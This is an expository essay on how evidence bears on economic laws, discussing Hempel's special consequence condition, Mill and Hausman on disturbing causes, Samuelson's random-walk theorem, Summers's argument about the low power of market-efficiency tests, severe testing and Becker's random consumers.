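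In an invented example, 1,000 towns have two petrol stations each. In some towns, the owners have agreed to fix prices, so the two stations' prices move together. In others, the owners have no agreement but buy from the same wholesaler, so their prices also move together. In the rest, the owners have no agreement and buy from separate wholesalers, and their prices move separately.

An investigator then learns which towns have owners who often phone each other. Owners who fix prices have to talk. Owners with separate wholesalers also phone quite often, to borrow fuel when a delivery is late. Owners who share a wholesaler run short at the same time, so they have nothing to lend each other and seldom call.

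| | All towns | Towns where the owners often phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing (prices move together) | 200 | 120 |
| Same wholesaler (prices move together) | 400 | 84 |
| Separate wholesalers (prices move separately) | 400 | 196 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Price-fixing occurs in 20 percent of all towns and in 30 percent of those where the owners phone each other, so the calls are evidence of price-fixing. But prices move together in 60 percent of all towns and in only 51 percent of those where the owners phone each other. The calls make a shared wholesaler, the most common reason for prices to move together, so much less likely that they also make the law less probable.

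In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed the special consequence condition, which says that evidence that confirms a hypothesis must also confirm everything that follows from it. Rudolf Carnap pointed out in 1950 that "confirm" has two meanings. If it means making a claim highly probable, say above 90 percent, the condition holds, because a law is at least as probable as any theory that implies it. If it means making a claim more probable than before, the condition can fail, as it does in the petrol towns.

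Indirect evidence is most reliable when the theory is already well established. An astronomer who is 99 percent sure of Newton's theory should be at least 99 percent sure of what it implies about the new moon. If evidence raises the probability of a theory from 20 to only 30 percent, a law that the theory implies must be at least 30 percent probable, but it may already have been more probable than that. One then has to ask how the evidence affects the chance that the law is true even though the theory is false. Economists usually have to ask this, because theories of markets are seldom as secure as Newton's.

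### Confidence that comes from the premises

Economists often trust a derivation more than its record of predictions justifies. Hausman attributes this to a method he traces to Mill, in which confidence comes mostly from the premises. Mill compared such a science to the study of tides. Scientists know how the sun and the moon attract the sea, but the shape of the shore and the ocean floor also affects the tides. A prediction for one harbour may therefore be wrong even though the theory of gravity is right.

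In Hausman's version of the method, economists proceed as follows:

1. They start from plausible generalisations about the main causes at work, such as that people prefer a larger gain to a smaller one.
2. They add simplifying assumptions about the circumstances and deduce a prediction.
3. They test the prediction.
4. If it succeeds, they count this in favour of the whole set of assumptions. If it fails, they look for a mistake in the deduction, a disturbing cause or a missing cause before they give up the generalisations.

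When a prediction fails, it is often reasonable to blame a disturbing cause rather than the generalisation behind the prediction. Suppose that an economist is 90 percent sure of a generalisation and thinks there is an even chance that something is disturbing a particular market. If the generalisation is true and nothing is disturbing the market, the prediction is certain to succeed. Otherwise, it succeeds half the time. After a failed prediction, the economist should still be about 82 percent sure of the generalisation, but about 91 percent sure that something was disturbing the market.

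Blaming a disturbance for a failed prediction becomes less plausible with each failure. An economist who starts out 90 percent sure of the generalisation should be only 36 percent sure after the prediction fails in four markets with unrelated disturbances. Someone who starts again from 90 percent after each failure will never reach this conclusion.

A critic may also object that anyone can protect a false law by blaming disturbances. Hausman's example is the claim that, other things equal, horses have six legs. A disturbing cause excuses a law's failure only if investigators can detect the cause separately and show that it would have had the required effect. Bennett's appeal to aircraft size partly meets this test.

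Another objection is that the generalisations are false if taken literally. Firms do not always maximise profits, and people who prefer A to B and B to C do not always prefer A to C. Hausman answers that such generalisations describe tendencies, which are causes that keep operating when other causes interfere, as gravity still pulls on a book lying on a table.

This answer protects the premises, but it weakens their support for any particular regularity. A higher wage makes an extra hour of work more rewarding, so people tend to work more, but it also makes them richer, so they tend to take more time off. An economist may be confident of both tendencies and still not know whether hours will rise or fall. That depends on the relative strength of the tendencies in a given population, which is a collocation in Mill's sense and has to be measured.

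Hausman attributes economists' overconfidence to their commitment to economics as a separate science, in which a few causes account for nearly everything of interest, rather than to a mistaken theory of evidence. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people would choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but would then ask a higher price to part with the second bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They paid their subjects real money and took other precautions, but the reversals persisted. Hausman thinks that economists were still too slow to consider psychological explanations, and if he is right, they were reluctant to study the disturbing causes that they were willing to blame.

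### The random walk before it had a theory

Friedman defended the hypothesis that firms maximise profits partly by considering what happens to firms that do not. However a firm makes its decisions, it will grow if they are profitable and run out of money if they are not, so the firms that last will behave roughly as if they were maximising profits. He put even more weight on the fact that the evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict the hypothesis.

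The reductio about share prices also relies on competition to remove exceptions. Traders who foresee a rise buy early and bring it forward, as with the January gain that disappears once everybody knows about it. If they foresee a fall, they sell early and bring that forward too. Any changes that remain must be ones nobody could have predicted.

The evidence came before any rigorous version of this argument. In 1934 Holbrook Working observed that changes in many economic series, especially commodity prices, looked largely random, and that the prices resembled a running total of random numbers. He complained in *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series* that economic theory had fallen far short of recognising what this implied.

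In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in 19 indices of British industrial share prices and in the prices of cotton in New York and wheat in Chicago. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, quotes Kendall's conclusion that it was almost as if each week "the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price. Kendall expected economists to reject the idea. One economist, Sig Prais, thought Kendall might be right but was studying markets of no great economic interest.

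Fama's own figures show roughly how well the law fitted. For the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average between about 1957 and 1962, the average correlation between one day's price change and the next was 0.026. Eleven of the 30 correlations were more than twice their standard errors, so daily changes were probably not quite independent. But a correlation of 0.06 accounts for only about 0.36 percent of the variation in the next day's change, too little to help an investor much.

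The random walk was thus an empirical law in Mill's sense, and Fama says the accumulated evidence made economists feel compelled to explain it. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had stated and tested the law in 1900, reasoning from the principle that a speculator's expected profit should be zero, but economists ignored his work for sixty years.

### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson supplied the rigorous derivation in 1965. Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, a reprint of that paper, describes the result as "a fairly sweeping theorem". It concerns futures contracts, in which a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of a commodity for later delivery. Delcey, in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, reconstructs the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

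1. On the day of delivery, the futures price must equal the commodity's ordinary market price, *P*. Otherwise traders could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and make a certain profit.
2. Before that day, nobody knows *P*. Samuelson assumes that today's futures price equals the expected value of *P*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, given what people know today.
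3. Tomorrow's futures price will likewise equal the expected value of *P*, given what people know tomorrow.
4. By a theorem of probability called the law of iterated expectations, today's forecast of tomorrow's forecast is today's forecast. A person who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it now.
5. The expected change in the futures price is therefore zero.

A martingale is a series whose expected change is always zero. Suppose a wheat contract has two months to run. The price on delivery will be $4 a bushel if the weather is good in both months, $6 if it is good in one, and $8 if it is bad in both. Good and bad weather are equally likely in the first month, and each has a 75 percent chance of continuing into the second. The futures price starts at $6. After a good first month it falls to $4.50, which is 75 percent of $4 plus 25 percent of $6, and after a bad one it rises to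 $7.50.

The price changes in this example are unpredictable even though the weather is partly predictable, because traders had already allowed for the tendency of good weather to continue. From $4.50, the price has a 75 percent chance of falling by 50 cents and a 25 percent chance of rising by $1.50, so the average change is zero.

The example also shows that Samuelson did not derive exactly what Kendall had observed. In a random walk, the possible changes and their probabilities are the same at every step, but here they differ between the two months. The theorem rules out a predictable average change but allows other patterns. Fama reports that large daily changes in share prices tend to be followed by large changes in a random direction. This contradicts a random walk but is compatible with a martingale.

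The second step contains nearly all the economics. It assumes that the price equals the expected value of *P*, which requires traders to know the probabilities, use them fully and demand no reward for taking risks. Samuelson wrote only that it was "tempting to assume" that people would bid the price to this level. The first step holds because traders could otherwise make a certain profit. No such profit is available before delivery, because a trader who buys below the expected value may still lose money. Given the assumption, the conclusion follows in about a line. According to Delcey, Samuelson hesitated for years to publish because the result was so simple.

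The theorem did, however, remove a reason for disbelieving Kendall's evidence. Random price changes had seemed to imply that ordinary economic causes had no influence on prices, but Samuelson showed that one should expect such changes if traders anticipate those causes well. *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly* (Samuelson 1973) extends the argument to shares priced at the expected value of their future dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Even if the dividends follow a predictable path, the share price moves unpredictably, apart from a steady return.

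The derivation also gives some idea of where the law should fail, which observers could not have learned from Kendall's charts alone. Kendall's wheat prices were for immediate delivery, which the theorem does not cover. If merchants expect wheat to cost much more in spring, they can buy it in autumn and store it, which reduces the price difference. But if they expect the price to fall at the next harvest, they cannot supply the new crop before it is harvested, so the predictable fall may remain.

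Economists already knew the pattern when they derived it, so its agreement with the data was not a new test of the theory. Larson (1960), in *Measurement of a Random Process in Futures Prices*, nevertheless thought economists should choose a model of price movements mainly on economic grounds, since tests of fit had little power to distinguish between models. That is sensible only if the economic premises are more secure than the fit. In Samuelson's case, whether they are depends on the second step.

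### Which patterns traders can remove

The reductio rules out only patterns that somebody would profit by removing. Fama and Marshall Blume tested "filter" rules on the Dow shares. Under a 1 percent filter, an investor buys a share when it has risen 1 percent from its last low, then sells it and bets on a further fall when it has dropped 1 percent from its next high. Very small filters did better than holding the shares, but they required so many trades that even the fee paid by members of the exchange, about 0.1 percent for each purchase and sale, cancelled the advantage. Prices were slightly predictable, and the pattern survived because trading on it cost more than it earned.

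Traders may also choose not to exploit a pattern because they dislike the risk. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $150 or $50 next year, and the interest rate is zero. Its expected value is $100, but investors may pay only $90 in a normal year, and only $80 in a recession, when they can least afford a loss. Its expected return is then 11 percent in normal years and 25 percent in recessions. Anyone who reads the news can predict the difference, but nobody can profit from it without taking a risk that most investors would rather avoid. Prices therefore need not be a martingale, even if investors are perfectly rational and informed. Stephen LeRoy showed this rigorously in 1973, and *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy* (Lucas 1978) reached the same conclusion with a different model.

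In *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay strongly rejected the random walk for weekly American share returns from 1962 to 1985. For an index that gave all companies equal weight, the correlation between one week's return and the next was about 0.3, far higher than in Fama's daily figures for single shares. Citing LeRoy and Lucas, they concluded that the rejection had few implications for whether the market was efficient. That is fair, but if efficient markets can produce either predictable or unpredictable returns, then unpredictable returns are weaker evidence of efficiency than economists had supposed in 1970.

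Predictable falls are harder to exploit than predictable rises. A trader who does not own a share can profit from a fall only by selling short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and buying it back later. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) pointed out that under New York Stock Exchange rules, the lender of the share kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them. Suppose similar shares earn 10 percent a year and one overpriced share will earn 4 percent. A trader who sells it short at $100 and buys it back a year later at $104 loses $4. Investing the $100 at 10 percent in the meantime would turn that loss into a gain of $6. Without the use of the money, short sellers would correct the price only if they expected the share to lose value.

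Miller's objection applies to short sellers, but owners of the overpriced share can sell it without borrowing anything. The pattern will persist only if enough of the shares belong to people who do not know they could do better elsewhere. The objection therefore depends on investors who disagree or pay little attention, as well as on the rules for short selling. Large investors who sell short now usually receive some interest, which leaves less room for such patterns.

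In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz directed a reductio at the efficient market hypothesis itself by questioning the assumption that somebody is always looking for mispriced assets. Research costs money. If prices already reflected all information, people who paid for research would do no better than people who merely looked at prices, so nobody would pay for it. But then prices would not reflect the information, and research would become profitable again.

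They also worked out what could happen instead. In their model, part of an asset's return is knowable for a fee, and the rest is pure luck. Traders who pay the fee buy more when they learn that the return will be high, so the price rises and reveals some of what they know. The others watch the price, but they cannot tell whether it is high because of good news or because little of the asset happens to be for sale. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when both groups are equally well off. The fraction of the knowable variation that the price fails to reveal is then

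(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the fee, and *n* is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, about 11 percent of the variation stays hidden. Doubling the fee raises this to 22 percent. Random variation in supply does not appear in the formula, because more of it attracts just enough additional informed traders to offset its effect. If there is none at all, the market has no equilibrium.

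Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one kind of trader and normally distributed returns, and said they had no general proof. But the paradox hardly depends on those details. It weakens the claim that prices reflect all information much more than it weakens the random walk. Anyone can look up past prices for almost nothing, so simple patterns in them should not last long. Assessing a mining company's accounts or the prospects for next year's coffee crop takes much more work, and prices have to leave some profit for the people who do it.

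### Unpredictable prices and correct prices

The random walk does not establish whether a share's price is close to what the company is worth, which is often what investors and officials want to know. Samuelson's 1973 theorem shows that if shares are correctly valued, their price changes are unpredictable. Many people have inferred the converse, that if price changes are unpredictable, shares must be correctly valued. In 1984 the economist Robert Shiller called this inference one of the most remarkable errors in the history of economic thought.

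Suppose a company is worth $500 a share, but fashion also moves the price up or down by a dollar each day, as if by a coin toss. Nobody can predict the next day's change. After ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, the price will typically be about $50 away from the company's value. An investor who knows the true value can hardly profit from this, because the gap is as likely to grow as to shrink. The only advantage is a slightly higher dividend per dollar invested when the share is underpriced.

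Charron (2017), in *Inefficient Debate*, distinguishes "technical" efficiency, which means that nobody can predict prices, from "fundamental" efficiency, which means that prices match underlying values. Charron argues that economists need a further hypothesis, which they have not tested, to infer one from the other. The efficient market hypothesis includes both claims, so Kendall's evidence makes it more probable. But as with Engel's law and the January shares, the evidence may support only one of the two claims.

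## Why surviving many tests may prove little

By the late 1970s, few claims in economics had survived as many tests as the efficient market hypothesis. Researchers had searched share prices for patterns in dozens of ways and could seldom reject it. In 1978 the economist Michael Jensen wrote that no other proposition in economics had more solid empirical evidence behind it. *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* quotes his remark before presenting contrary evidence.

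Such a record is very strong evidence by one well-known standard of proof. Friedman wrote in 1953 that the evidence for a hypothesis "always consists of its repeated failure to be contradicted" and accumulates for as long as people use the hypothesis. He was defending the claim that firms maximise profits, and he admitted that the evidence for it was hard to document because it was scattered through memoranda and articles about practical problems and tended to become part of the folklore of economics.

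If this is the right standard, a market law with a long enough record doesn't need a derivation. But a claim can also survive for a long time because nobody has tested it in a way that could show it to be false.

### Four views of a clean record

Suppose someone claims that the price of cod in two harbour markets never differs by more than a dollar. If the claim is false, a larger gap would appear on 2 percent of calm days and on 60 percent of stormy days, when boats cannot carry fish from one harbour to the other. An inspector checks on ten calm days and never finds a gap of more than a dollar. A false claim would pass all ten checks about 82 percent of the time, but it would pass a single check on a stormy day only 40 percent of the time. Passing one check on a stormy day is therefore better evidence for the claim than passing ten on calm days.

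Taken literally, Friedman's sentence favours the ten calm days. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he attached great confidence to a hypothesis that has survived many "opportunities for contradiction", and he wanted predictions definite enough for observation to show them wrong. A calm day is hardly such an opportunity, but Friedman offered no way to measure how good an opportunity a test provides.

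The philosopher Karl Popper counted a result as support for a claim only if it came from a severe test, meaning a serious attempt to refute the claim. He would have ignored the calm days and called the claim "corroborated" by the stormy one. But he did not think corroboration made a claim probable. According to *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, he gave universal theories a probability of zero. He also did not think anyone was justified in relying on a corroborated claim in future, which is a problem for a fish merchant who has to decide where to sell tomorrow's catch.

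Bayesians say that evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. To find the new odds on the claim, they multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is about 1.2 for the ten calm days and 2.5 for the stormy day. Someone who first gave the cod claim an even chance should give it 55 percent after the calm days alone, or 71 percent after the stormy day alone. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach only 22 percent after the stormy day.

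Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, do without starting probabilities. In their definition, a claim passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

1. The result agrees with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who had not mastered it would hardly ever score so high. Similarly, three stormy days without a gap are good evidence for the cod claim because they would have exposed a false claim about 94 percent of the time. The ten calm days would have done so only 18 percent of the time.

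Popper disagrees with the Bayesians and with Mayo about whether a good record is a reason to rely on a claim. Mayo (2006) objects that preferring claims that have survived severe tests is pointless unless one can show that such tests reliably expose errors, and that Popper's followers feel bound to deny that their tests do. The objection seems right, because if storms did not reliably expose price gaps, surviving one would be no reason to prefer a claim.

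The Bayesians and Mayo disagree about whether a claim's initial plausibility matters. A Bayesian who gave the cod claim one chance in a thousand of being true would still think it about 98 percent likely to be false after three stormy days. For Mayo, it has passed a severe test, however implausible it seemed beforehand. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) describes finding well-tested claims and finding highly probable claims as different goals. She also objects that likelihood ratios alone never lead to rejecting a hypothesis. Bayesians can add a rule, such as rejecting any claim whose probability falls below 1 percent, but she thinks they would then have to show that the rule seldom leads to mistakes.

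Despite these differences, everyone on this list except perhaps Friedman would give little weight to a test that a false claim would almost certainly have passed. Many tests of market efficiency turned out to be like this.

### Summers's calculation

Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, asked how often the standard tests would detect a market that was badly wrong. To answer, he had to describe such a market exactly. In his example, the price of shares differs from their true value by an error that fades slowly:

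this month's error = 0.98 × last month's error + a new random error

The errors have a variance of 0.08, so a typical error is about 28 percent of the true value, and half of any error disappears in about three years. Summers chose the other numbers so that monthly returns would vary about as much as real ones. Changes in the errors account for three quarters of that variation, and news about companies accounts for the rest.

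Prices in this market are partly predictable, because shares that a fad has pushed up tend to fall back. But they fall back very slowly. If a fad adds 5 percent to the price this month, only about a tenth of a point of that disappears next month. The expected correlation between one month's return and the next is

−(1 − 0.98)² × 0.08 / 0.0042 ≈ −0.008

where 0.0042 is the variance of monthly returns. Fifty years of data contain 600 months, and with 600 months the estimated correlation will typically be about 0.04 away from the true one by chance alone. To have an even chance of rejecting efficiency, a researcher would need just over 5,000 years of data.

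More frequent data would not help. Summers (1982), in *Do We Really Know That Financial Markets Are Efficient?*, an earlier version of the paper, calculated that using daily returns reduces the chance error to about 0.009 but also reduces the correlation to be detected to −0.0005. Testing thirty monthly correlations together would still require about 1,200 years of data. Even a researcher who knew the true value of the market in every month would have only about a one-in-two chance of rejecting efficiency with 50 years of data.

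Economists had also been impressed by how quickly share prices respond to announcements. Prices in Summers's market respond just as quickly, because they move with the true value while the error stays the same. The speed of the response therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis.

In one real case, the tests missed a known error. Summers cites a study by Schaefer of a British government bond called Electricity 3%. Other bonds offered a better deal to investors in every tax situation, so the bond was certainly overpriced. But its returns fluctuated so much relative to theirs that the difference in average returns was not statistically significant.

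### What each passed test is worth

These figures can be used to measure how strongly a non-rejection supports efficiency, though Summers did not do so. Suppose a researcher rejects efficiency if the estimated correlation is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. With a true correlation of −0.008 and a standard error of 0.041, the power of the test is 5.44 percent. In an efficient market, the test would still reject efficiency 5 percent of the time. The probability of a non-rejection is thus 95 percent in an efficient market and 94.56 percent in Summers's market, so the likelihood ratio in favor of efficiency is about 1.005.

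| Record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of efficiency, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One non-rejection, power of 5.44% | 1.005 | 50.1% |
| Twenty independent non-rejections, power of 5.44% | 1.10 | 52.3% |
| One non-rejection, power of 80% | 4.75 | 82.6% |

The last column assumes that Summers's market is the only alternative to an efficient one. It would take about 340 of the weak tests to provide as much evidence as the single strong one.

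Even the ratio of 1.10 is generous, because twenty independent tests would require twenty separate 50-year histories. Tests on the same share prices are not independent, however many researchers run them. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, thought that the first tests of the 1960s might have been independent enough for the usual statistics, but found this hard to believe of the many later tests that used the same data.

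Merton described another possible bias in the record. A researcher who found a profitable pattern could sell it to money managers instead of publishing it, while one who found nothing could still publish. If enough researchers did this, most published tests would support the efficient market hypothesis even if each test was fair.

The estimated correlation is only slightly more informative than whether the test rejected the hypothesis. Even an estimate of exactly zero, the best possible result for efficiency, would be only 1.02 times as probable in an efficient market as in Summers's.

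The same estimate would be strong evidence for a more modest claim. If the true correlation were −0.1, an estimate of zero or higher would occur less than 1 percent of the time. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the correlation is above −0.1 passes with a severity of more than 99 percent, while the claim that it is above −0.008 passes with a severity of only 58 percent. The data therefore justify saying that last month's return is nearly useless for predicting this month's, but not that prices are close to true values, which requires ruling out much smaller correlations. Mayo and Spanos call it a fallacy of acceptance to treat a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it.

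A test's power depends on the rival hypothesis, so one can also object that Summers chose a rival that suited his argument. If monthly returns had a correlation of 0.15, the same test would detect it about 95 percent of the time. Economists therefore learned something when they failed to find correlations of that size. But slow swings of fashion are a plausible rival. Keynes had written about them in 1936, and anyone who claims that prices reflect true values has to rule them out.

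### Who takes the blame for a failed test

A failed test of efficiency is also hard to interpret. The hypothesis is that prices reflect information properly, but a researcher cannot tell whether a return is too high or too low without a model of what investors should expect to earn. Every test therefore tests efficiency and such a model together, so a failure may mean that either one is wrong. This is known as the joint hypothesis problem. In his second survey, in 1991, Fama concluded that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

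Dividend yields are a good example. When dividends are high relative to share prices, returns over the next few years tend to be higher than usual. According to Fama, dividend yields account for about a quarter of the variation in returns over two to four years. Most early tests assumed that the expected return never changes, and on that assumption the pattern contradicts efficiency. But the assumption may be wrong. Investors may demand higher returns in bad times, which would lower prices and raise yields even in an efficient market. Or investors may sometimes be too gloomy, and prices recover when the gloom passes.

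Fama and his colleague Kenneth French looked for evidence that would separate the two explanations. If low yields signalled a bubble about to burst, they should predict losses, but they rarely did. Fama conceded that this would not convince a believer in bubbles, who could say that shares earn so much on average that a bursting bubble lowers the return without making it negative. He also conceded that if low yields had predicted losses, a defender of efficiency could have replied that pricing models do not require expected returns to always be positive.

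When a test of market efficiency fails, it can be reasonable to blame the pricing model, just as it can be reasonable to blame a disturbing cause when one of Mill's tendencies seems to fail. Merton thought that the other assumptions in the early tests were often less likely to be true than efficiency was. But it is a mistake to count every success as evidence for efficiency and every failure as evidence only against the pricing model, because then nothing that happens in the market could count against efficiency.

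The pricing model hardly matters over very short periods. An expected return of 10 percent a year is about 0.04 percent a day, so if a share jumps 20 percent on the day of a takeover bid, no plausible error in the model could explain it. For this reason, Fama considered studies of announcements the most direct evidence on efficiency. But these studies cannot detect Summers's slow errors. Researchers need many years of returns to detect those, and over that time a small mistake in the pricing model adds up to a large one.

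### Searching for slow reversals

Robert Stambaugh pointed out in a comment on Summers's paper that slow errors should be easier to see over long periods. On Summers's figures, the correlation between one five-year return and the next is about −0.23, almost thirty times the monthly figure. But 50 years contain only ten separate five-year periods, so the chance error is about 0.3.

Poterba and Summers (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, looked for the best test available. They simulated 25,000 histories of a market much like Summers's, each 60 years long, and counted how often each test rejected the random walk. The test on monthly correlations rejected it 7.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the 5.44 percent calculated above, because they used longer histories and looked only for negative correlations. The best of their practical tests rejected it about 19 percent of the time.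 Even the best theoretically possible test, which requires knowing exactly how the simulated market behaves, rejected it only 24 percent of the time.

The practical test compares how much returns vary over different periods. In a random walk, the variance of returns over eight years is eight times the variance over one year. If prices tend to return to a normal level, gains and losses partly cancel over time, and the variance grows more slowly. For shares on the New York Stock Exchange between 1926 and 1985, Poterba and Summers found that the eight-year variance was only about four times the one-year variance. They estimated that temporary swings typically took prices 15 to 25 percent away from their longer-run level.

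This was close to what Summers had imagined, but the evidence was fragile. A random walk would produce a result this extreme about 8 percent of the time when companies were weighted by size, and only 0.5 percent of the time when they were weighted equally. Leaving out the first ten years, which included the crash of 1929 and the worst of the Depression, removed nearly all of the effect from the size-weighted index but not from the equally weighted one. In markets outside the United States, the variance over eight years averaged about 75 percent of what a random walk implies, but the standard error was 29 percentage points.

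Fama called tests of this kind "a statistical power failure". Their low power is a fair reason not to believe in slow reversals on this evidence, and equally not to count the earlier non-rejections as support for efficiency.

Poterba and Summers went further and questioned the usual 5 percent threshold. At that threshold, a researcher will seldom reject the random walk when it is true, but will usually fail to reject it when it is false. They calculated that minimizing the sum of the two error rates would require a threshold of 40 percent. Using 5 percent makes sense only if wrongly rejecting the random walk is about three times as bad as wrongly keeping it, and they saw little theoretical reason to favor the random walk so strongly. Someone who trusts the assumptions behind Samuelson's theorem will see more reason to do so.

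### The rejection in weekly returns

The random walk did fail a powerful test. *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* reported a weekly correlation of about 0.3 for a share index, based on 1,216 weeks of data. On the simplest formula, the standard error is about 0.03, so the correlation was roughly ten standard errors from zero.

The random walk lasted so long partly because earlier researchers had mostly looked where the pattern was faint. For single shares, the average correlation between one week's return and the next was −0.03, because events that affect only one company obscure whatever is predictable. Those events largely cancel in an index. The correlation was 0.42 for an index of the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for an index of the largest fifth. But Lo and MacKinlay could generally no longer reject the random walk for the market as a whole when they used four-week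 returns. Someone who tested only single shares, or only monthly returns, could have kept confirming the random walk for decades.

Some of the correlation might have been an illusion. If a small company's shares do not trade on the day news arrives, their recorded price responds late, which makes an index look predictable. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if a tenth of all shares failed to trade on a typical day, this would produce a weekly correlation of only 0.02. Even if half failed to trade, which is quite unrealistic, the correlation would be only 0.17.

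The rejection of the random walk did not support Summers's alternative either. His model implies negative correlations between returns, but the correlations in the weekly data were positive. The random walk was false, but these data gave no reason to believe in slow reversals. They also did not refute market efficiency, because expected returns may vary in an efficient market.

### Professional investors

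The best defence of market efficiency came from the returns of professional investors, who were paid to find exceptions to it. Merton granted that academics had tested only simple trading rules and that professionals might have better ones, which they would keep secret. But if professionals had better rules, their funds should have beaten the market. Jensen had studied 115 American funds from 1945 to 1964 and found that, after adjustment for risk, the average fund trailed the market by 1.1 percentage points a year, or 0.4 points before expenses. Later studies of insurance companies and bank trust departments gave similar results, and funds that had beaten the market had about an even chance of doing so again.

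Summers replied that skilled managers could not prove their skill in the time they usually have. In his example, a manager knows that the market is 28 percent too cheap. The manager can expect an extra return of about 0.56 percent in the next month, but monthly returns typically vary by 6 percent. Over three years the expected gain is about 14 percent, still less than half of the typical variation over that time, so even a manager who knew the true value of the market would quite often look unskilled.

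Skill at picking individual shares is no easier to judge. If a fund's skill adds 1 point a year and its return typically differs from the market's by 5 points, an investor would need about 96 years of returns for an even chance of demonstrating that skill at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Merton conceded that fund returns vary so much that Jensen's results could not rule out managers earning back their fees of a quarter of a point to one point.

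Average results across more than a hundred funds are more informative than any single fund's record, and they are strong evidence that professionals as a group have no method for making large, reliable profits. Summers did not dispute this, but he doubted that speculators could identify mispriced shares any better than economists, since both have the same data. If they cannot, fund managers will fail to beat the market whether or not prices are close to true values. Their failure is therefore good evidence that prices are hard to predict, but very weak evidence that prices are correct.

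### When survival does count

To be informative, a test must have power against a rival hypothesis that somebody has reason to believe. Summers mentions the finding that sunspots do not help to predict share returns. Suppose a researcher has so much data that the test would detect a sunspot effect 99 percent of the time. If an inefficient market has a one in a thousand chance of being driven by sunspots, passing the test gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001 for efficiency against inefficiency in general, because almost every inefficient market would also have passed.

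Sato and Kanazawa's study of price impact came much closer to a fair test. They examined more than 2,000 cases and did not find the differences between stocks that Gabaix's and Farmer's theories implied. This result supports Sato and Kanazawa's claim of a universal exponent because respectable theories had given definite reasons to expect such differences.

Later research on weekly share returns provides another example. Hong, Linton and Zhang (2015), in *An investigation into multivariate variance ratio statistics*, corrected a flaw in Lo and MacKinlay's method for calculating standard errors and extended the data to 2013. For 1994 to 2013, tests on one group of companies at a time no longer rejected the random walk for medium and large companies. On the simplest formula, about 1,000 weeks of data give a standard error of 0.03, so the largest companies' earlier correlation of 0.14 would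 be more than four standard errors from zero. Turbulent years such as 2008 make the true standard error larger, but the test would still have had a good chance of finding the old pattern. The failure to reject is therefore evidence that the pattern has weakened. It does not show that the pattern has disappeared, because tests on all the groups together still rejected the random walk, though less strongly.

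Friedman's own greatest success as a forecaster owed little to a hypothesis having survived many tests. In 1968 he denied that there was a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, although about a century of British data supported the rival view, a stable Phillips curve. His forecast was risky, but by 1971 American inflation was far higher than a stable curve would have implied.

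## Regularities that would appear whatever the mechanism

Some regularities pass powerful tests but do not support the theory economists use to explain them, because almost any other theory would imply them too. More data could eventually have made up for the low power of the tests of market efficiency, but it cannot help here, because nobody doubts that these regularities exist.

### Buyers who choose at random

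In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker showed that consumers who choose at random still obey the law of demand, which economists have often treated as evidence of rational choice. Suppose that households each have $100 to divide between coffee and everything else, and that every division is equally likely. They spend an average of $50 on coffee, which buys 10 bags at $5 each or 5 bags at $10. One household may buy more coffee after the price rises, but the average over thousands of households will fall.

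Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the choices need not be equally likely. Whatever the probabilities,

average quantity = average share of income spent on the good × income / price

The one-line proof assumes that the average share of income spent on a good stays the same when its price changes. If coffee takes half of income, this assumption hardly matters, because the share would have to reach 100 percent to keep the quantity sold from falling when the price doubles. If coffee takes 4 percent, a rise to 8 percent is quite possible. A limited budget is therefore a much weaker guarantee of the law of demand for goods that take a small share of income than for goods that take a large share.

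Becker also considered households that repeat their last purchase whenever they can. Suppose that when coffee rises to $10 a bag, each household receives an extra $50, which lets those that bought 10 bags or fewer repeat their purchase, but not those that bought more. If the households that bought more choose at random from what they can afford, average sales per household fall from 10 bags to 6.25. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, argue from such cases that orderly markets are not evidence that buyers are rational.

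Becker wanted to defend standard economics against complaints that its consumers were unrealistic. But he admitted, in a passage quoted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, that the main evidence for saying that households behave "as if" they were rational equally justifies saying that they behave "as if" they were irrational. Rational choice does not even guarantee the law of demand, which Becker's random buyers always follow on average. A poor family that lives mainly on bread may buy more of it when its price rises, because the family can no longer afford meat.

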